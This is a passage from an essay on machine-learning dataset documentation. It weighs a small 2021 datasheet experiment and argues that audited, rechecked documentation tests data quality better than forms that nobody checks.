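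Both studies measured how completely authors reported their work, not whether the work improved. An experiment by Karen Boyd (2021) comes closer to testing whether documentation helps its readers. Machine-learning engineers worked on a problem using a flawed dataset, and those who received a datasheet raised ethical concerns more often than those who did not. The experiment had only 23 participants and focused on ethics, so it cannot show whether datasheets help people notice wrong labels or missing values.

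The objection therefore seems right about forms that nobody checks, but weaker against documentation in general. A builder can write "we took care to ensure quality" about any dataset, but it is harder to report 36 errors in 400 random Spanish messages without doing an audit. Publishing the audited items with the verdict on each would let a reviewer recheck a few dozen of them, which tests the documentation better than checking whether every section has text.
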